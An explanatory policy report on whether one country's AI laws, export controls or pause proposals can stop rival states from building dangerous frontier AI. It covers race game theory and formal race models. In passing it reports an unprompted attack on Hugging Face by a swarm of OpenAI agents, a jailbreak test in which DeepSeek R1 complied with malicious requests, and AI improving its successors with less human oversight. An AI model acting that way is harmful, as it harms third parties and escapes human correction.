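# Can national AI rules stop other states from building dangerous AI?

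## What national AI rules cover and which states they do not reach

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Several governments have passed laws on these systems since 2023, after researchers and some AI companies warned that a future model could cause mass harm if someone misuses it or its makers lose control of it. Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento or Beijing can regulate companies within their jurisdiction, but a laboratory elsewhere can do the same work under different rules or none.

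A central dispute in AI policy is whether one country's rules can keep another from building dangerous AI. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, argues that domestic regulation alone is not effective because no country has a monopoly on AI development, the harms would cross borders, and governments hesitate to regulate first for fear of falling behind.

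In this report, a unilateral rule is a law, ban, subsidy or other incentive that one country adopts without an agreement binding others. A dangerous AI programme is a project to build AI that could cause mass harm, run without adequate safeguards. A holdout state is one that refuses limits other states have adopted.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three outcomes as one. A rule might prevent a foreign programme altogether. It might delay the programme by one year or five, which matters only if somebody uses the time. Or it might make the programme safer, for example if foreign engineers copy tests that a law elsewhere made standard. A rule that fails to prevent a programme may still delay it or make it safer, and a rule that delays a rival may do nothing to improve the rival's poor safeguards.

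### How far a national law reaches

A state has firm legal authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies, including much of what those companies do abroad. A state with a large market can also influence foreign companies by setting conditions for selling there.

The European Union's AI Act uses access to the EU market to regulate foreign developers. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on that market, whether the provider is based in the EU or in a third country, according to INNOQ's *Article 2*, an online edition of the Act's scope clause. The Act therefore applies to Chinese and American developers with European customers, but mostly not to developers without them.

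The EU AI Act's exemptions matter more here than its reach. *Article 2*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private bodies. *Recital 24*, also published by Mishcon de Reya, explains that defence belongs to the member states under the EU treaties and that public international law is the better framework for it. So the Act does not bind even a French or German military programme, let alone a foreign one. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a German forum for constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to distinguish in practice from ordinary public security, which the Act does cover, so the limits of the exemption are unclear.

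A second gap is that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal use has not released it. Applying rules from the point of release is sensible for a consumer product, but it is late for a system whose makers might lose control of it during development.

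American rules have a narrower reach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but the US Constitution bars US states from regulating the federal government's operations. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary arrangement with American companies, and no foreign government is a party to it.

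China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, which would include most military laboratories.

National AI rules mostly govern companies and their products, and a foreign state's own programme need not involve either. A country could ban frontier training on its soil and forbid its companies to do it anywhere, but that law would not give it inspectors inside a foreign ministry of defence, and courts generally grant foreign states immunity for sovereign acts. A government can still withhold things that the foreign programme needs, which is the purpose of export controls.

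### The Brussels effect

The best reason to think that a unilateral rule can have effects abroad is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. CeSIA describes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply the EU standard everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. For example, an American maker of facial recognition software for public spaces would face strict EU duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and might build every copy to meet them. In the de jure form, other legislatures write similar laws, either to stay aligned with the EU or because they see its approach as a model.

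Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, "has yet to materialize in AI". Many potential imitators have given up on hard regulation, or have looked to regional bodies or to bilateral relationships with Washington and Beijing. This is partly because Europe has little chip manufacturing and few frontier AI companies, so critics can say that it regulates an industry in which it has no stake. However, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers transparency, safety and security, although the code is non-binding and, in Chatham House's view, vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

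Even if the effect were much stronger, it would still work by threatening lost sales, so it would not reach an army or intelligence service, which sells nothing in Europe. A company that serves both commercial and government customers can offer a compliant model in Paris and build a different one for its own government. The rule could still help indirectly. If a state programme starts from a commercial model, some of the testing and safeguards behind that model may carry over. That would make a foreign programme somewhat safer, but it would not prevent the programme and probably would not delay it.

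### Four reasons for holding out

Skeptics of national AI rules often say that some "unreasonable" state will ignore them. Governments described this way have quite different motives, so a measure that influences one may have no effect on another.

Some governments' leaders think the warnings about dangerous AI are exaggerated or concern a distant future. Chatham House describes AI as still a peripheral concern for decision-makers and suspects that durable international governance may come only in response to a crisis. Evidence of the danger could change these leaders' minds. Another country's law is weak evidence, but a law that costs that country's own industry a lot is stronger, because it indicates that the people issuing the warnings believe them.

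Other governments accept the danger for the sake of power. Chatham House describes the goal as a system that would give its owner a strategic advantage no rival could match. A government that reasons this way welcomes restraint abroad because it removes a competitor. More information about the risk will do little to dissuade it, because it has already weighed the risk and accepted it.

A third motive is distrust. The government would stop racing if it were confident that its rivals would stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A unilateral rule offers some reassurance, but little if it exempts the military or if the next parliament can repeal it. Such a government lacks verification, a way to check what the other side is doing.

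Some governments, in rich states as well as weak ones, cannot control their own AI developers. Chatham House finds that regulators mostly lack the computing resources, technical staff and legal authority to examine proprietary models for themselves. It adds that major private laboratories spend more in a week than the £100 million over two years that Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Governments that cannot control their developers need technical help and legal powers more than they need pressure from abroad.

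It is hard to tell these cases apart from outside. A government that wants dominance and one that only fears its rival's dominance will both buy chips, build data centres and say they are acting defensively. Ministries within one government may also disagree, so the labels describe motives better than whole countries. A state can also move from one category to another after an accident or an election.

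### What a frontier programme needs

A state that wants to build frontier AI can do so only if it has chips, electricity, skilled staff, methods and money. Countries differ most in their access to chips.

Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that in 2026 Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American designer Nvidia. One frontier supercomputer can use 200,000 AI chips, cost more than $7 billion and draw 300 megawatts, according to 2025 figures in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*.

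Electricity supply determines how fast those chips come into use. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, says in The National's *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* (2026) that the obstacle is finding places where the grid can supply a very large data centre. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American facility over $500 million across its life, more than a doubling of its electricity price would.

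Staff and methods cross borders more easily. Researchers move between countries and publish their work, and China leads the world in AI research papers and citations (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). But companies keep their most valuable training methods secret, so a newcomer can learn only part of what it needs from published papers.

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones and earn far more from it. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $764 billion in capital spending by five large American companies and $102 billion by four Chinese ones. These totals are only a rough guide because they include infrastructure other than AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A state that wants an AI programme badly enough can cover such a shortfall from its budget.

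### Who has the computing power

Analysts count compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, more closely than any other input. They usually convert different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, explains how to do this by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of an H100.

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same research that China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18%, but that many of them are weaker models. India has 1.6%, according to a Hindi-language explainer from ABP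 Live, and NDTV puts the EU below 5%.

Published shares of AI computing power differ because analysts count different things. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* measured known clusters by location, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* measured ownership and excluded smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* gave a rough total in H100-equivalents.

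| What the figure counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | not given | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| H100-equivalents, October 2026 | over 30 million | about 1 million, plus almost 1 million rented in Southeast Asia | ChinaTalk |
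| Electricity use of all data centres | 45% | 25% | The National |

The American lead in AI compute ranges from fivefold to about thirtyfold, depending on the row. Part of the spread arises because ChinaTalk's low figure for China counts Chinese-designed chips. ChinaTalk's analyst calls everyone's numbers hazy. The electricity row shows that power constrains China much less than chips do.

However, a small share of the world total can still be enough for a very large training run. One million H100-equivalents would fill about five clusters of the 200,000-chip size that NDTV describes, if the chips were roughly as powerful as H100s and their owner could gather them in one place. China spreads its chips across many companies and uses a good part of them to serve customers. If the government could order those companies to pool their chips, it would have enough for such a run, though American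 developers would have more and could run many experiments at once.

### China, host states and states with little AI industry

China is the only potential holdout outside the United States with large amounts of every input. The two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database of notable models. China's weak point is the scale of its individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of the 60 or so very large AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026.

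China also relies on hardware that others control. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total. Chinese firms also rent compute abroad, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* attributes two-fifths of China's AI compute to foreign cloud services. Foreign law does not govern servers in China, but Malaysia can inspect, license or switch off a server that a Chinese firm rents in Johor.

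Some countries with no frontier developer are also involved, because they import AI chips or host large data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. NDTV cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. The United Arab Emirates is building a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and the first 200 megawatts of its Stargate data centre were nearly finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) reports that the Emirati company G42 shares that project with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and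 SoftBank.

A host of this kind has land, electricity and capital, but the chips, models and much of the expertise belong to foreigners. If its government seized the machines, it would have computing power for a few years, but no obvious way to replace them and few people who know how to train a frontier model. The more immediate risk is that the host rents capacity to a programme that other countries are trying to limit. Wealthy allies of the United States are not necessarily better placed. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation when Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in June 2026.

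North Korea illustrates a different problem. It has no realistic prospect of training a frontier model in the near term, because it lacks a leading-edge chip industry and United Nations sanctions restrict its trade. But it could steal a model or download an open-weight one, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone with the hardware to run and modify. The danger would then come from misuse of a model built in another country. A national rule can do more here than it can about China, because a law on security and release in the model's country of origin applies before North Korea can obtain a copy.

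## The argument that if some states hold back, others will build it anyway

Governments that consider limits on frontier AI usually hear that a rival would build the same systems anyway. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. The state with the most capable AI gains large economic and military advantages.
2. Several states can build such AI, or will be able to, because nobody can keep the knowledge and equipment from them for ever.
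3. At least one of those states wants the advantages more than it fears the danger, or does not trust the others to hold back.
4. A law in another country changes neither what that state can do nor what it wants. It also removes a competitor, which makes winning easier.
5. No authority above the states can force it to stop.

If all five are true, restraint by the willing states cannot prevent a dangerous AI programme elsewhere. Many people who make the argument also claim that the eventual builder will be less careful, or have worse intentions, than the states that held back, but that claim needs its own evidence.

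China is at present the only state outside the United States that fits premise 2, but one such state is enough for the argument. Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because a government that races only out of distrust has less reason to continue once it can see that its rival has stopped.

The conclusion is also only about prevention. The five premises don't establish how much longer a foreign programme would take without American models to copy and American competitors to catch up with.

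### From Vinge to Amodei

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, stated the argument early and bluntly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected machines more intelligent than humans to appear between 2005 and 2030. He called this event the Singularity because the models people use to predict the future would stop working at that point.

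Vinge thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He still believed people could have some influence over how the change came about, and he suggested more research on tools that extend human intelligence, such as better interfaces between people and computers.

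His case rests on human competitiveness, but it is doubtful that fear would keep a government racing if it expected its own machine to kill everyone. That government would gain nothing by building the machine first. Fear would keep it racing only if it feared a rival's machine more than its own, or thought the rival would go ahead regardless.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei applied the argument to states in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, since it needs little more than data and raw computation. If one company refused to build it, he says, competitors would do so almost as quickly. And if democracies halted their whole industry, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".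 He does not see how anyone could convince them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and the means of enforcement are so weak.

Vinge's "someone else" could be anybody, but Amodei has in mind states that need chips, so he can propose something Vinge did not consider. Democracies could deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow them for a few years, and use that time to build AI more carefully. In a footnote he says a longer delay is impossible because those states will eventually make their own chips. He therefore accepts premise 2 in the long run but thinks export controls can keep it from holding for a while. A few years would be a large share of the time remaining if powerful AI is one or two years away, which he considers possible, but would matter much less if it is fifteen years away.

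Amodei's company builds frontier AI, and his argument allows it to keep doing so. He may still be right, but his confidence about what authoritarian governments would do is not independent evidence. He has since added proposals for industry coordination and global cooperation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).

### Three policies from the same premises

American opponents of regulation take the argument to mean that the country should leave its AI companies alone. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors who reject this reasoning, collect examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Announcing a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should beat China through innovation and should not burden developers with European-style rules. Industry lobbyists used the race with China to defend a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth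 went further, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, in which AI does not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended.

To reach this conclusion, one must also assume that domestic rules slow developers enough to matter and that being first protects a country from the danger. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would probably take them little time to follow. Being first may protect a country from a rival's weapons, but it offers no protection if the country loses control of its own system.

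Amodei accepts much of the argument but still wants regulation. He would put competition between companies in democratic countries under a common legal framework while export controls hold authoritarian states back. This policy of staying ahead works only if democracies can keep their lead and then use the extra time for safety work. A company with a two-year lead over China may have only a two-month lead over its nearest American competitor, and the shorter lead will often determine how much testing it does.

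Campaigners for a pause also recognize that one country's restraint leaves others free to carry on, so they ask for a treaty that covers all of them. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, quotes the activist group PauseAI as asking primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, who writes that the aim is to have enough major powers willing to stop that no country falls behind by agreeing. These campaigners accept that no authority can now force a holdout to stop, but they think states could create one or agree on terms that each would want to keep.

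People who agree that other states will build dangerous AI anyway can still support different policies, because they disagree about how dangerous racing is, how long a lead lasts and whether rivals would accept a deal.

### A game between two states

Whether racing is always the better choice depends on how dangerous it is. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two states each choose to hold back or race. If both hold back, each scores 0. The winner of a race scores +10 and the loser −10, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. A disaster lowers each state's score by 100. The chance of disaster is p if one state races and q if both do.

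The expected results are:

- Racing while the other holds: 10(1 − p) − 100p
- Holding while the other races: −10(1 − p) − 100p
- Both racing: −100q each, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out

| Result for one state | p = 5%, q = 10% | p = 15%, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other holds | +4.5 | −6.5 |
| It holds, the other races | −14.5 | −23.5 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 |

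With the lower risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. By racing, a state gets 4.5 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −10 instead of −14.5 if the other races too. Both states therefore race and get −10, although both would have got 0 by holding back.

Vinge's argument fits a case where one state passes a law against racing while the other carries on. The law cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, which is worth 5 points to the state that passed it. But that state also expects to lose 9.5 points by coming second, so it ends up 4.5 points worse off, and the other state has no reason to follow.

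With the higher risks, the states are in an assurance game. If its rival holds back, a state does best to hold back too, because racing alone would bring −6.5 instead of 0. If its rival races, the state still does best to race, because −20 is better than −23.5. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. A state that is unsure should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above 35%.

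The switch between the two games comes at p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. A state gains by racing against one that holds back if p is below that figure, and loses if p is above it. A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint even if it thinks disaster is unlikely. A one in ten chance is enough here, because the loss from disaster is ten times the gain from victory.

Whether a state should join a race also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Racing is the best reply to racing only if q, the risk when both race, is below 10% + 0.9p, where p is the risk when only one does. When p is 15%, the limit is 23.5%. If a second racer raised the risk to 25%, a state would do better to hold back even against a rival certain to race, because it would get −23.5 by holding back and −25 by joining in. People who argue "They are racing, so we must" seldom estimate this added danger.

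#### When the two states disagree about the danger

Suppose state A believes the higher figures and state B the lower ones. B races whatever A does. A would prefer to hold, but it can see that B will race, so it races too. A now expects −20 by its own estimate, and by B's estimate each state expects −10. Both would prefer mutual restraint. Premise 3 needs only one unworried government because the state that sees less danger determines the outcome for both.

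Two changes could lead B to hold in this game. Evidence could persuade B that p is above 9.1%, in which case it would hold if it expected A to hold. Alternatively, somebody could change B's payoffs by penalizing racing. A penalty of more than 4.5 points would make holding the better choice for B, whatever A did.

The two states can also end up racing by mistake. If both believe the higher figures but each thinks the other believes the lower ones, each will race because it expects the other to. Saying "we think this is dangerous" may not correct the error, because a state that hoped to win would also want its rival to be frightened. Restraint is more convincing when the rival can see it or when it puts the state at a disadvantage.

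The result also depends on what each government wants. A government that valued victory at +30 would race against a rival that held back even at p = 15%, expecting +10.5. More evidence would change its choice only if it raised the estimate of p above about 23%. A government that valued victory at +10 and defeat at −50 would still prefer mutual restraint at the higher risks. But it would need to be 77% confident that its rival was holding back before it held back too, instead of 35%, so it would need much better verification even though it has no wish to dominate anyone.

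This game has one move and only two options. Real governments make decisions over years, can watch each other and can slow down without stopping. This gives them more chances to build trust, but also to cheat.

### What formal race models add

The two-state game treats the danger as fixed, but in practice it depends on how careful the competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes that the central choice in a model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

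A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

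Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1, the value at which the most capable team possible would tie with the least capable team possible if the first took every precaution and the second took none.

| Chance of disaster at µ = 1 | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
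|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every column. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. A larger µ, which means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners, always lowers the risk because cutting corners gains a team less ground.

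Surprisingly, they find that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams take the most precautions when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, and a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks. This isn't an argument against all verification, because verification can also show that a rival is not racing, which is what two states in an assurance game need to know.

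The model cannot test whether others would build dangerous AI anyway, because no team in it can abstain from the race. It does show how much the danger of a race varies with hostility and the number of competitors. It also gives some reason to think that a country can reduce the danger by withdrawing. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability and hostility is at its maximum, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 75%, although the country that withdraws gives up its own chance of winning.

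*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In its model, one of two states starts ahead, but technical knowledge grows over time with an element of chance, so the other may catch up. In every period, each state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

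Whether a clear lead is safer than a close race depends on how hostile the two states are and how far behind the laggard is. If their rivalry is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer. If they are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to match it quickly, but Russia might.

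This is a problem for anyone who wants to stay ahead of a capable, hostile state. A lead may give the leader more time but also push the laggard into recklessness. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the gap, and the model does not estimate that gap for the United States and China.

In the same model, safety research can raise or lower the total risk. Making a technology safer lowers the risk of any given version, but it can also encourage states to deploy more powerful versions that they would otherwise have left alone. The second effect can outweigh the first until the technology is already fairly safe, after which further improvements reduce the total risk. Sharing safety knowledge with a rival therefore does not always reduce the risk.

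A related model bears on premise 5. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that two competitors can sometimes avoid a race without an outside enforcer. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both keep the bargain because each gains from it. When technological supremacy is very valuable, whether such a pact can work depends on how far the laggard is behind.

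These results are all theoretical. They show which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but none of the papers estimates p, q or e for any real pair of governments.

### Objections to the race framing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept much of the case for racing but argue that it still fails on grounds of national self-interest. They use AGI to mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Advocates of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it first, and that a rival is already racing or is likely to. The two philosophers question the assumptions about domination and about the rival.

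They present the argument as four payoff tables, and each table after the first changes one number. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold | Race alone | Hold while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
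| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They argue that racing is more dangerous, partly because alignment would remove only one of several risks. A state could still misuse an AI that obeyed it perfectly, and a frightened rival could still start a preventive war. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Tests that reveal a dangerous model achieve little if nobody is willing to stop, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

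The winner may not dominate, because it might need a large lead to do so, and large leads are hard to keep. Rivals could steal a model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop the most capable states. Rivals might also sabotage or bomb the data centres of a state whose lead was growing.

The conclusion depends heavily on the final row. With the numbers in the third row, racing is never worse than holding and is better if the other side races, so a cautious government would race. Holding becomes the best reply to holding only when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, which requires states to cooperate well enough to collect the benefits. Somebody who thinks cooperation with China is impossible will reject that increase. The two-state game above becomes an assurance game because of a higher estimate of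 the danger from racing alone, so it doesn't require any bonus from cooperation.

In all four tables, racing remains the best reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They call that situation unrealistic, since a state's own behaviour affects what its rival does. They also deny that an AGI race was under way when they wrote, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. This evidence is from 2025, and government policy can change faster than their argument allows for. The point that declaring a race gives a rival a reason to join it is more durable.

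The lawyers Arbel and Tokson object to describing competition over military AI as a race. The space race ended when a country reached the Moon, but military AI has no such finish line. A state could turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory only by conquering its rival, crippling its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should say so openly.

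Arbel and Tokson also think that leading companies' advances help their competitors catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies can also copy one another by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

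This evidence both supports and weakens the argument they oppose. If knowledge spreads easily, a rival can build powerful AI even when others try to stop it, which supports premise 2. But the advantage from being first will also be short, which weakens premise 1 and the case for sacrificing safety to win. The two lawyers admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because they depend on manufacturing skill and huge investment. AI chips are made with those same machines, so AI algorithms may spread quickly while the hardware does not.

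AI that improves itself could make a small lead decisive. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns usually diminish and electricity and hardware would still limit the leader. Amodei reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and speeds up the company's work on its next models. He thinks AI could be building its successors without human help in one or two years. If he is right, a few months' lead could matter a great deal. Hurrying would also be dangerous then, because people would have less opportunity to notice and correct mistakes.

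The case against the race metaphor is strongest against the conclusion that a country should not regulate. It gives less reason to think that a rival would stop. Even without a finish line, a government that expects continuing military and economic benefits has reason to keep competing, however short-lived each lead is.

Scott Alexander complains that people argue against a unilateral pause when almost nobody wants one. In his dialogue, a supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can monitor and enforce. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally because China would race ahead. The supporter repeatedly explains that the pause would be mutual and asks whether the opponent doubts that China would agree or fears that it would cheat, but always gets the same answer. Alexander quotes David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests for a pause,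 who proposes that company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

The complaint is fair as it applies to campaigners for a treaty. In the two-state game, at the higher risks, a state gets −23.5 by holding back alone and 0 if both hold back, so an argument against holding back alone doesn't count against a joint halt. But the complaint does not answer Amodei, who treats a halt by democracies and a halt by everyone as separate proposals. He objects to a halt by everyone because he thinks nothing could enforce it.

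## The case for keeping a lead by restricting chips and technology

A government can stop its own companies from selling a rival state the equipment for building frontier AI, even though it has no power to forbid that state to build it. Supporters of export controls, the rules that ban such sales or require a license for them, think this could make it safe for one country to be cautious. If the controls keep a careful country well ahead, it can slow down, test its systems thoroughly and still reach each new level of AI before its rivals.

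The plan requires the United States to protect its lead and to use it to proceed more cautiously. So far, it has decided only to protect the lead. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Trump administration has kept the controls on the most advanced chips, but Trump dismissed demands for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

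### The main proposals

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind. To reach the larger lead, Anthropic recommends that the United States and its allies:

- stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and leaks in the controls on chipmaking machines
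- stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by distillation
- promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese suppliers

Anthropic focuses on China because no other country besides the United States has well-funded, highly skilled laboratories working at the frontier, and because the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking. It also distrusts Chinese safety practices. It says only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

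The company argues that a close race would push firms in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. A large lead would relieve that pressure. The paper's recommendations explain how to get a lead, but none of them would slow American developers down or make anyone use the lead for safety.

Anthropic's chief executive took up that problem in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gives two reasons. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

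1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

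Amodei thinks that spending even an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He says that pausing made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then.

The same essay calls for Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He also says slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation.

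In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for American legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

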